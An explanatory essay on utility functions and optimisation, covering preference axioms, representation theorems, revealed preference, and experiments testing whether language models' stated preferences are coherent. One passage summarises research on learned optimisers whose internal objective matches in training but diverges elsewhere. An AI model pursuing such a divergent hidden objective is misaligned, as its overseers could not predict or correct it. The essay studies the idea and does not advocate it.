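# When a system can be described as optimising a global utility function

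## What does it mean to optimise a global utility function?

In mathematics, to optimise is to find the best member of a set. The textbook form, as in TeachBooks' *Formal definition*, starts from a set A of allowed inputs and a function f, called the objective function, that gives each input a real number. The task is to find an element x₀ of A such that f(x₀) ≥ f(x) for every x in A, or f(x₀) ≤ f(x) if smaller values are better. For an engineer looking for the cheapest bridge that will carry a given load, A is the set of bridges that can carry the load and f is their cost.

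People now use the word "optimise" for much more than explicitly stated problems. Economists say that shoppers maximise utility, biologists that natural selection maximises fitness, and computer scientists that a trained program pursues a reward. Some of these claims are theorems under stated conditions, while some are so loose that they would be true of any object, even a brick. Telling them apart requires a few terms, mostly from economics and the philosophy of choice.

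### Rankings and the numbers that stand for them

An outcome is a result, state or history that a system could bring about. Suppose Mara has a free Saturday and four possible outcomes: a day at the lake, at the museum, at the cinema or at home. Her preference relation records, for any two outcomes x and y, whether she considers x at least as good as y (written x ≽ y). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) derives strict preference and indifference from this relation. She prefers x to y if x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, and she is indifferent between them if both hold. Mara likes the lake best and home least, and she is indifferent between the museum and the cinema.

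Mara's preferences are complete if, for every pair of outcomes x and y, at least one of x ≽ y and y ≽ x holds. They are transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. A relation with both properties is a global ordering (a total preorder), which is a single ranking of everything in the domain, with ties allowed. Transitivity is a strong requirement. Four outcomes make six pairs, and Mara could answer each pair in three ways (the first, the second, or a tie), which gives 729 complete sets of answers. Only 75 of them are transitive. With five outcomes, 541 out of 59,049 are transitive, which is less than 1%.

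Completeness fails when an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Sometimes reflection reveals a preference the person already had but hadn't noticed. Other cases could be resolved in several ways or remain unresolved.

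Transitivity can fail less obviously when differences are too small to notice. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee in a row, the first without sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste the difference between adjacent cups, so a drinker may well be indifferent between any two of them and still much prefer the first cup to the last. No assignment of numbers can represent these preferences, because if every two adjacent cups had equal numbers, the first and last cups would too.

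If a global ordering exists on a finite list of alternatives, it is easy to represent with numbers. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the economist's model of choice, gives the example of a person who writes the alternatives on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and tied ones on the same row, and then numbers the rows in any way that gives higher rows larger numbers. Any such numbering is a utility function. Here are two for Mara.

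| Outcome | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | 3 | 100 |
| Museum | 2 | 5 |
| Cinema | 2 | 5 |
| Home | 1 | −40 |

An ordinal utility function represents only the order of the options, so U and V are equivalent as ordinal functions. They differ when the sizes of the gaps between values matter. Suppose Mara can choose between the museum for certain and a coin toss between the lake and home. If she goes by the average of U, the toss is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as the museum. If she goes by the average of V, the toss is worth (100 − 40)/2 = 30, more than the museum, so she takes the toss. A utility function is cardinal if the differences between its values are meaningful in this way. Theorems establish which conditions on a person's choices guarantee that a utility function of either kind exists.

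Utility is a way of recording Mara's preferences, not a substance she tries to collect. Economists once thought of it as a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could accurately measure such a quantity, and that social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons of better and worse. Preference then became the basic notion. If a landslide blocks the lake road and Mara goes to the museum, she has maximised her utility, because no option still open to her ranks higher. The same would be true if she had gone to the cinema. According to the chapter, this is all economists mean by "maximising utility", and the phrase gives no information about what people want or why.

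The ranking also depends on how one describes the outcomes. Hardly anyone has a fixed preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer", but people do have preferences between them at seven in the morning with cereal, or on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. In the chapter, each outcome must therefore include everything that matters to the agent. The claim that a system has a utility function is incomplete without a list of the outcomes.

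### Two meanings of "global"

A utility function is global if it gives a single ranking over the whole domain. "Global" has a different meaning in "global maximum", which is a function's highest point anywhere, whereas a local maximum is only higher than the points around it. A system stuck at a mediocre local maximum can still be following a single global utility function.

A small example shows the mistake. Seven squares in a row have heights 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 8 and 6. A simple hill-climbing program moves to the higher of the neighbouring squares if that square is higher than its current one, and otherwise stops. From the first square it climbs to the third, at height 5, and stops there, although the sixth square has height 8. From the fifth square it would have reached the top in one step. The program used one function throughout, and that function ranks all seven squares, but the program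 has no way to cross the dip at the fourth square.

An agent can also choose the best option without having a global ordering of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a person who must choose one of five objects and knows that she prefers A to each of the others. She can choose A without ranking the remaining four among themselves.

Evolution and learning mostly proceed by small steps, so they may not reach the best possible mechanism. *Optimization principles, revisited* (Bialek, 2026) compares performance on a biological task to height on a landscape with many dimensions, one for each adjustable feature of the mechanism. If the landscape resembles the energy of a spin glass (a model of many randomly interacting magnets), it has exponentially many local peaks, and no reasonable step-by-step process finds the highest. If it is smooth, the highest peak is easy to reach. Bialek says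 nobody knows which picture fits real organisms. An imperfect eye or enzyme is therefore weak evidence against the idea that selection has followed a single function, and a nearly perfect one doesn't prove it.

### Three readings of "it optimises U"

Someone who says that a system optimises U may mean one of three things. The system may contain U and use it to decide what to do, as a chess program does. It may only behave as a maximiser of U would, whatever is going on inside, as a consistent person does. Or the value of U may go up as the system runs, as it does when a ball settles in a bowl, if U is greater when the ball is lower. These are different claims, but people often switch between them without noticing.

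The chess program contains the function it optimises. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, outlined a machine that scores a position by a formula f. The formula subtracts Black's material from White's, counting 200 for the king, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and makes small corrections for weak pawns and for the number of available moves. For each move White could make, the machine calculates f after the Black reply that leaves f lowest, then picks the move with the highest result. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, which score +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies, so the machine plays the first. A programmer can find the queen's value in the formula and change it from 9 to 2, and the machine will start giving away its queen.

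But f need not rise as the game goes on. In an exchange of queens, it rises by 9 and falls by 9 a move later, and against a stronger opponent it will fall over the whole game. The presence of f also doesn't guarantee that the play looks like maximising f over any longer stretch. For example, a machine that looks two moves ahead will take a pawn even if this loses its queen on the third move.

Shannon also considered a machine that uses no formula. It would hold a "dictionary" of every possible position, about 10⁴³ by his estimate, with the correct move for each. He dismissed the design as unfeasible, but it is useful as a thought experiment. If the entries came from a complete calculation of the game, the dictionary machine would make the same moves as a machine that performed that calculation during play. Both would behave as perfect maximisers of the result, but the dictionary machine would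 look up its moves without comparing alternatives, because the search that produced the dictionary took place earlier and elsewhere.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, build their definition on this difference. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. They care about the internal objective because systems with different objectives can behave identically in training and differently elsewhere. For example, a program trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red may have learned to head for doors or to head for red things. Either objective would take it to the door in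 those mazes, but in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second would take it to the furniture.

Mara is the standard case for the as-if reading. If her choices always fit the ranking in the table, she behaves as a maximiser of U would, and equally as an ordinal maximiser of V. Presumably she has no such numbers in her head. The best-known illustration of this reading is in Milton Friedman's *Essays in Positive Economics* (1953), in a passage that Evonomics reprints. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he could work out the angles from formulas at lightning speed. We need not believe that he does, only that he somehow gets essentially the same result, since otherwise he would not be an expert.

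People have long disagreed about whether a person like Mara also contains her ranking, if not the numbers. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* instead treats preferences as states of mind that combine with beliefs to cause what people do. On that view, Mara has a ranking in her mind that helps cause her choices, much as Shannon's formula helps determine which moves are chosen. This seems the more natural view of people, who can prefer one thing and choose another because they are mistaken about what is on offer. But nobody can tell which view is right from a list of what Mara did on her Saturdays.

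Her utility need not rise over time either. She might go to the lake one week, to the museum the next because the road to the lake is blocked, and stay at home the third week because everything is shut. U then falls from 3 to 2 to 1, even though she made the best available choice each week.

The ball in the bowl is the reverse case, in which a quantity increases as the system runs but nothing in the ball or bowl represents it or compares one position with another. If the ball is released near the rim, it rolls back and forth until it comes to rest at the bottom. Its height rises and falls on the way, but friction steadily reduces its mechanical energy (potential plus kinetic), so the negative of that energy increases. With a single hollow, the ball ends up where a minimiser of height would put it. If the bowl also has a deeper hollow on the other side, a ball released gently beside the shallow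 hollow settles in the shallow one. Its energy still falls throughout, but a system that chose the lowest point would put the ball in the deeper hollow.

### Why the hard cases are disputed

Three cases are hard to classify under these readings. The centrifugal governor holds a steam engine near a set speed, using a pair of spinning weights that swing outward and close the throttle as the engine speeds up. A reflex arc is a nerve path from a sense organ to a muscle, such as the one that pulls a hand off a hot stove before the person decides to move it. Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that leave more offspring become more common.

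Part of the dispute is over what "optimising" means, so the two sides can agree on every fact about a machine and still classify it differently. *Defining optimization*, a research page from agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), says that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system and that people tend to feel they know one when they see it. Its broad definition counts anything that settles into a fixed state from many starting points, which would include the ball and the governor, and it reserves the word "agent" for the more interesting cases. The definition that Hubinger and colleagues use excludes the governor, because a governor has no candidates to search among.

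A test based on behaviour alone, though neater, would count too many things as optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a brick maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever the brick does and 0 to anything else. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder (2025)* finds a similar problem with unreachable goals. If a mouse can do nothing to get the cheese, no behaviour serves that goal better than any other, so a mouse that wanders at random passes for one pursuing cheese. Sensible qualifications can exclude this example, and one published measure gives a score of zero to a mouse in a maze without cheese. The 2025 paper then alters the examples and argues that whether a system counts as goal-directed still depends on how the observer divides up the world.

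With natural selection, the disagreement is also about biology. Bialek complains that both camps tend to argue from general principle: one holds that a billion years is long enough to get things right, the other that a changing environment never lets a population reach the optimum. He asks instead for a definite statement of what "best" means and what is possible. This can be given in favourable cases, such as the insect's compound eye, which is a dome of small lenses on a head of radius R. Lenses of width d divide the view into patches of angle d/R, so smaller lenses give a finer picture. But light of wavelength λ spreads by an angle of about λ/d as it passes through each lens, so smaller lenses also blur the picture more. The two effects balance when d is roughly √(λR). Horace Barlow measured specimens in a Cambridge museum and found that lens size does grow with the square root of head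 size across many species.

That as-if description has real content, because the measurements could have contradicted it. It applies to eyes in good light; in dim light larger lenses do better, since each catches more light. It also describes a product of selection. To conclude that selection itself maximises something, one would need a single scale for weighing sharp sight against everything else an insect needs. Bialek doubts that anyone has such a scale even for a well-studied trait. For example, human eyes can register single photons, and the cells that do it are among the body's heaviest users of energy. Biologists may be able to estimate how much energy these cells use, but they have no idea how to compare it with the benefit of seeing in the dark.

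## When can choices be represented by one utility function?

A common scale of the kind that Bialek finds missing for the eye exists only if comparisons between outcomes meet certain conditions. Representation theorems give these conditions, showing that some utility function reproduces a set of preferences or choices if and only if the conditions hold. The conditions are mild for a short list of outcomes, but continuous quantities and gambles require more. An observer who sees only a few choices needs a different kind of test.

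### Finitely many outcomes

For a finite list of outcomes, completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee a utility function. To construct one, let u(x) be the number of outcomes that x beats or ties, including x itself. For Mara, the lake beats or ties all four outcomes, so it gets 4. The museum and the cinema get 3 each, and home gets 1.

To see that this always works, suppose x ≽ y. By transitivity, x beats or ties everything that y beats or ties, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If x is strictly better, u(x) also counts x itself, which y neither beats nor ties, so u(x) > u(y). Conversely, suppose u(x) ≥ u(y). Then y cannot be strictly better than x, since that would make u(y) > u(x). By completeness, x ≽ y.

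Completeness and transitivity are also necessary, because the relation "at least as large as" between numbers has both properties. If Mara preferred the lake to the museum, the museum to home and home to the lake, her utilities would have to satisfy u(lake) > u(museum) > u(home) > u(lake), which is impossible.

### Infinitely many outcomes

With infinitely many outcomes, the count can be infinite. If the outcomes can be listed as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, a sum of weights can replace the count. x₁ gets the weight 1/2, x₂ gets 1/4, x₃ gets 1/8 and so on, and u(x) is the total weight of all the outcomes that x beats or ties. This total never exceeds 1, and the same proof works.

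A continuous quantity, such as an amount of water, has more possible values than any list can hold. Preferences over such outcomes must meet a further condition to have a utility function. A complete and transitive preference has a utility function if and only if there is a set D of outcomes that can be listed, such that whenever x ≻ y, some d in D satisfies x ≽ d ≽ y. Mathematicians call D a countable order-dense subset. The condition is associated with the economist Gerard Debreu, who worked on the problem in the 1950s.

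For someone who always wants more water, the fractions can serve as D, since a fraction lies between any two different amounts. The utility function is again built from weights. An outcome's utility includes the weight of d once if the outcome is at least as good as d, and a second time if it is strictly better. When x ≻ y, some d in D lies between them, and its weight counts more times for x than for y. If d is strictly better than y, the weight counts at least once for x and not at all for y. If d ties with y, it counts twice for x and once for y.

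Lexicographic preferences fail the condition. Suppose an airline scores every flight plan for safety s and comfort c, each a real number from 0 to 1. It always prefers the safer plan and considers comfort only to break exact ties, as a dictionary considers the second letter of a word only when the first letters match. This rule puts all the plans in one consistent order. But for every value of s, the airline prefers the plan (s, 1) to the plan (s, 0), and any plan ranked between them must have the same s. D would therefore need a separate member for every value of s, which is impossible because even an infinite list cannot contain every real number from 0 to 1.

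So a global ordering can exist without a utility function that represents it. This is a limitation of the real numbers, and it seldom matters in practice. If the airline scored safety (s) and comfort (c) in whole points from 0 to 100, the function 101s + c would represent its ranking exactly, because one extra point of safety would outweigh any difference in comfort.

Debreu also showed that, for ordinary bundles of goods, a complete and transitive preference has a continuous utility function if the preference is continuous. Roughly, a preference is continuous if a small enough change in either option never reverses a strict preference. The airline's preference is not continuous, because it prefers a plan with no comfort and slightly more safety to the plan (0.5, 1), however small the difference in safety, but prefers (0.5, 1) when the two plans are equally safe.

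### Gambles

So far utility has been ordinal. Averages of utility mean something only if the agent's preferences extend to lotteries, which give each outcome a probability. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that four axioms are necessary and sufficient for an agent to rank lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities.

Two of the axioms are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. They ensure that lotteries can be ranked, but they don't restrict how the value of a lottery depends on its prizes.

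Continuity provides a way to measure utility. In the lottery setting, it requires that if A ≻ B ≻ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. An agent who would refuse any chance of C, however small, violates it. For Mara, let the lake have utility 1 and home utility 0. The utility of the museum is then the chance of the lake at which she is indifferent between the museum and a gamble between lake and home. This chance is 0.5 under function U in the earlier table and 45/140, or about 0.32, under function V.

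Independence justifies ranking lotteries by their average utility. It requires that A ≽ B if and only if a lottery with probability p of A and 1 − p of C is at least as good as the same lottery with B in place of A, for any C and any p above zero. Replacing a prize with something equally good therefore doesn't change the value of the lottery. Suppose Mara's utility for the museum is 0.32, meaning that she finds it exactly as good as a 0.32 chance of the lake, with home otherwise. If she replaces the museum with this gamble in a coin toss between lake and museum, the toss becomes a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.66 chance of the lake, with home otherwise. Every lottery over her outcomes reduces in this way to a single chance of the lake, which is its expected utility. Her utility function u is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so any other function whose average ranks lotteries as she does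 has the form au + b with a > 0.

Independence is the most disputed axiom. Suppose a parent has one treat and two children, Ann and Ben. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. This violates independence, which implies that if "Ann gets it" and "Ben gets it" are equally good, an even chance of each is exactly as good as "Ben gets it". One can keep the axiom by treating "Ben gets it after a fair toss" as a separate outcome. That seems reasonable here, but with unlimited freedom to redescribe outcomes, one could make any behaviour fit.

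### Purchases and Afriat's theorem

These theorems assume that the observer knows the agent's whole preference relation, but observers usually have only a short record of its choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the work on this problem from Samuelson's 1938 axiom about purchases, through Houthakker's 1950 extension of it to chains of purchases, to Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem and the testing procedures Hal Varian published in 1982.

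Suppose we have a list of a buyer's purchases, where in purchase t she faces prices p_t and buys the bundle of goods x_t. If another bundle x_s would have cost no more at those prices, her choice reveals that she likes x_t at least as much as x_s. Economists then say that x_t is revealed preferred to x_s. The relation extends through chains, so if x is revealed preferred to y and y to z, then x is revealed preferred to z. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that she never buys a bundle when a cheaper one is on offer that her choices, singly or in a chain, have revealed preferred to it.

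Afriat's theorem, as Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states it, says that three things are equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of purchases s and t.
3. Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function exists for which every purchase was the best the buyer could afford.

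In the second condition, u_t is the utility of the bundle and λ_t is the value of a little more money at that moment. The condition is a finite system of linear inequalities, which a computer can check. If purchases of this kind fit any utility function without points of satiation, they also fit a concave one, which roughly represents a taste for balanced bundles and diminishing returns. The purchases therefore can never show that the buyer's real utility function isn't concave.

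Here is a record that fails.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Other bundle | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | A = (4, 2) | 10 | B = (2, 4) | 8 |
| (1, 2) | B = (2, 4) | 10 | A = (4, 2) | 8 |

At the first prices, the buyer could have bought B and spent the remaining 2 on one more unit of the first good, giving her (3, 4). She chose A, so U(A) ≥ U(3, 4), and if U increases with both goods, U(3, 4) > U(B). At the second prices, she could have bought (4, 3) for 10 but chose B, so U(B) ≥ U(4, 3) > U(A). No increasing function satisfies both conditions. The inequalities in Afriat's theorem, u_B − u_A ≤ −2λ₁ and u_A − u_B ≤ −2λ₂, can't both hold either. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

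This buyer is odd because she buys more of whichever good is more expensive. Suppose she had 8 to spend each time, and bought B at the first prices and A at the second. The other bundle would have cost 10 each time, so she could not have afforded it, and neither purchase would reveal a preference between A and B. Both purchases would maximise U = x₁x₂, the product of the two quantities, within her budget.

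GARP either holds or fails, so Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly it fails. For a given fraction e, a purchase reveals a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most e times what the buyer spent. The index is the largest e for which the contradictions disappear. In the table, each rejected bundle cost 8 when the buyer spent 10. Neither comparison counts when e is below 0.8, and both count when it is above 0.8, so the index is 0.8. One interpretation is that the buyer wastes up to a fifth of her budget.

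Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose a buyer at prices (1, 1) chooses (3, 1) when (1, 3) also costs 4. At prices (1, 2), she chooses (1, 3) for 7 when (3, 1) costs only 5. These choices violate GARP, but any e below 1 discards the first comparison and so removes the contradiction. Andrews proves that random prices avoid such exact ties with probability one if the buyer always spends her whole budget and each choice depends only on current prices and income.

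A buyer can also get a perfect score because no possible choices would have failed the test. If prices never change and only income does, anyone who spends the whole budget satisfies GARP, whatever she buys. The test can detect inconsistency only when the sets of affordable bundles overlap in ways that allow contradictory choices.

### Experiments with people

The best-known evidence against transitivity comes from Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, who claimed to produce consistent and predictable cycles under specified conditions. One of his tasks used simple gambles for money. A later set of five gambles of the same type shows how the cycle arises:

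| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| K | $100 | 50% |
| L | $96 | 54% |
| M | $92 | 58% |
| N | $88 | 62% |
| O | $84 | 66% |

Suppose someone choosing between gambles ignores differences of less than ten percentage points in the chance of winning and chooses the larger prize. She chooses K over L, L over M, M over N and N over O. But the chances for K and O differ by 16 points, which is too much to ignore, so she chooses O over K. Her choices form a cycle, even though each one follows from a sensible shortcut.

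Early replications supported Tversky, but later researchers questioned the statistics. People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so experimenters look at which option a person chooses more often. These majority choices can form a cycle even if the person's preferences never do on any one occasion. Suppose that someone ranks three options x, y, z from best to worst on a third of days, y, z, x on another third, and z, x, y on the rest. Over many days, she chooses x over y two-thirds of the time, and likewise y over z and z over x.

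In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence of intransitivity. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) describe a related objection, that Tversky's analysis did not allow true preference orders to differ between participants.

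The defence preserves transitivity, but not necessarily the single utility function. Someone whose ranking changes from day to day has several utility functions, unless the description of each outcome includes the day.

There is also newer evidence that real cycles occur. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2016) designed lotteries around a mathematical paradox. In a simplified version, a draw picks one of three equally likely numbers, and three tickets pay (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) depending on the number. The first ticket pays more than the second on two of the three draws, the second more than the third on two, and the third more than the first on two. Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices, even after considering explanations that combine transitive preferences with randomness. So it seems likely that gambles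 designed to produce cycles can do so, but this is little evidence of how often cycles occur in everyday choices, such as buying groceries.

Budget experiments address that question more directly. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested a large sample for consistency with utility maximisation. A 2011 blog post, *Who is rational?*, gives the sample size as 1,182 Dutch households. In each of 25 rounds, a computer drew a budget line at random and the participant divided tokens between a blue account and a red one. The lines differed in slope and often crossed, so participants had many chances to contradict themselves.

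Consistency varied a great deal. High-income and highly educated participants were more consistent than others, men more than women, and the young more than the old. A consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. Choi and colleagues report that this estimate controls for current income, education and family structure, and that adding controls for past income, risk tolerance and personality hardly changed it.

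This suggests that the score reflects something useful about how people decide, though it doesn't show that consistency makes them rich. The score doesn't measure whether a choice is wise, since someone who put every token in the blue account in all 25 rounds would satisfy GARP perfectly.

### Experiments with language models

Language models, programs trained to predict text, are convenient subjects for such tests because they will answer thousands of questions about what they would choose. In an early example, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. In each of 25 tasks, the model divided 100 points between two goods with random prices. Depending on the domain, the goods were two risky assets, money now and in a month, money for the decision maker and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Repeating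 the tasks 100 times in each domain produced 10,000 decisions. Andrews reports that the average efficiency index exceeded 0.997 in all four domains, higher than for human subjects.

But the score fell significantly when Chen and colleagues quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the affordable bundles were the same. It also fell when the model had to pick one of 11 bundles instead of naming its own division. A utility function defined on bundles cannot depend on how someone quotes the price. Andrews adds that the tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so a test with more of both might have found more contradictions.

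Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made a much broader claim. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall of 10% in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked most questions ten times in each order and averaged the answers. They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², so that

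P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit improved as models became more capable. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

Coin-flip answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so this is far more consistent than chance. But an exact utility function allows no cycles, and with about 20.7 million triples among 500 outcomes, a 1% rate would mean some 200,000 of them. The rate also depends on the task. When models judged competing answers to a question, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found transitivity violations at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

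Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear readouts on the models' internal activity. These predicted the fitted utilities, and their accuracy rose with scale. This result bears on whether a model contains a utility function or only behaves as if it had one. It shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the model uses it to choose.

### Wording, order and averages

The main criticism is that these preferences change with how a question is asked. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that answers change with a question's format and phrasing, and that switching the order of the options is enough to make the answers less consistent. Mazeika and colleagues had already addressed part of this criticism by varying the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The fitted rankings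 correlated strongly across versions.

They did find order effects, which they interpret as a way of expressing indifference. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was A. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. Averaging the two orders turns a constant "A" into a tie, and made the fitted utilities much better at predicting new choices. This interpretation is plausible for the car example, but it is less clear that it works in general.

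In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. They compared seven kinds of violation, such as disloyalty, at each of six levels of severity, and treated the two presentation orders separately. This gave 12 sets of choices for each model, or 60 in all. In 36 sets, the option that the model favoured in each pair fitted a single ranking. With seven items, coin flips would do so about once in 400 sets. Only 8 sets met a stricter standard, under which at least 90% of the choices in each pair had to follow the ranking.

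Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one block, physical harm moved from the worst violation to the second least bad in the model Grok's answers. A strong tendency to pick the first option could produce such a change. On Mazeika and colleagues' interpretation, the model would then be indifferent between most of the violations, and the ranking seen in either order would result from the presentation order.

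Averaging hid this variation. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers across severities and orders, four of the five models showed a single ranking, with physical harm the worst violation and disloyalty the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking did not match the ranking in any of the 12 sets of answers that went into it. A utility function fitted to averages can therefore predict the averages well but misdescribe how the model answers a particular question. But the study took its answers from the first word the models produced, before any reasoning, and models that reason first may be more stable.

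Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences of the kind Mazeika and colleagues found carry over to new cases. They built 100 "ladders" from the outcomes in Mazeika's study, each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed statements. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so it should never choose the ladder statement less often as that statement becomes more desirable. The table shows the share of ladder comparisons that passed this test.

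| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model was not the most consistent, which doesn't fit well with the idea that larger models are more coherent. The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. Even 25% is far above chance, since seven different numbers shuffled at random would be in ascending order only once in 5,040 times. The models seem to have real tendencies to prefer better outcomes, but these seem too inconsistent for an exact utility function to represent.

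### One ranking or several?

A model's answers may come from several consistent rankings, like those of the person whose order changes from day to day. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, people a runaway car might hit, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If one ranking plus random noise produced the answers, whenever a model usually chose x over y and y over z, it should have chosen x over z at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models violated this condition by more than chance would explain in nearly all cases, and the violations persisted when the researchers held the prompt and the order of the items fixed.

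A mixture of rankings often predicted the answers better. For the runaway car, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human respondents. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models may have absorbed the conflicting values of many authors. That may be part of the explanation, but the effective number was also 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, where only one ranking is correct and values are irrelevant. Some of the extra rankings presumably reflect gaps in knowledge or answering habits.

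Wasson and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result. Only 13 of their 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, while 36 fitted a single ranking. However, their single-ranking test requires only that the majority choices agree with one ranking. Suppose a model chooses x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time and x over z 60% of the time. These choices pass that test, but the 60% is too low for either one ranking plus noise or any mixture of rankings. A mixture can therefore fail the test for an exact fit and still predict choices better than a single noisy ranking.

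Gambles and sums of money test the cardinal part of utility. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, checked the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that models complied more often when they reasoned before answering. A reasoning version of the small model Qwen3 switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure sum. After a prompt that induced fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be willing to pay $10 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers departed from this pattern enough that the researchers thought no single utility function could faithfully summarise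 them.

A utility function that fits a model's questionnaire answers well may not describe its behaviour elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven models predicted an average of 94.4% of new choices between pairs of outcomes, but the same preferences failed to act as incentives for the models' behaviour. The models answered such questions as if they were maximising utility, which doesn't show that they pursue those outcomes in other settings.

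Most of these experiments also build in completeness by forcing the model to choose. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found near-perfect completeness in most models, but Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B scored close to zero on a test of whether they treated two identical portfolios alike. They could always produce an answer, even when the options were identical. *Mind the Gap* (2026) instead allowed 24 models to answer "equal preference" or "depends". When asked for stated preferences, individual models gave one of these two answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A utility function can represent "equal preference" as a tie, but "depends" may mean that the model has no ranking of the two options, or only that the question leaves out something that matters.

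## Can a system optimise without ranking every outcome?

A language model that answers "depends" when asked to compare two outcomes may not rank them, but it could still be good at getting results. How much ranking a system needs depends on the kind of optimising it does. To hit a target, it only needs to divide outcomes into successes and failures. To improve steadily, it needs a "better than" relation that has no cycles. Only a system that settles every trade-off consistently needs to rank all outcomes in a global ordering.

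### Hitting a target

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for looking for something good enough instead of the best. For example, a woman selling her house might decide to take the first offer of at least £300,000. If she refuses £280,000 and then accepts £310,000, she never hears from the buyer who would have paid £340,000. Simon argued that people satisfice because they have neither the information nor the time to find and compare every option.

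Strictly speaking, two classes do form a global ordering, in which the acceptable offers are tied with each other and rank above all the others, which are also tied. The seller maximises a utility function that gives 1 to an acceptable offer and 0 to any other. But this function leaves out some of what she wants, since she would presumably prefer £340,000 to £310,000.

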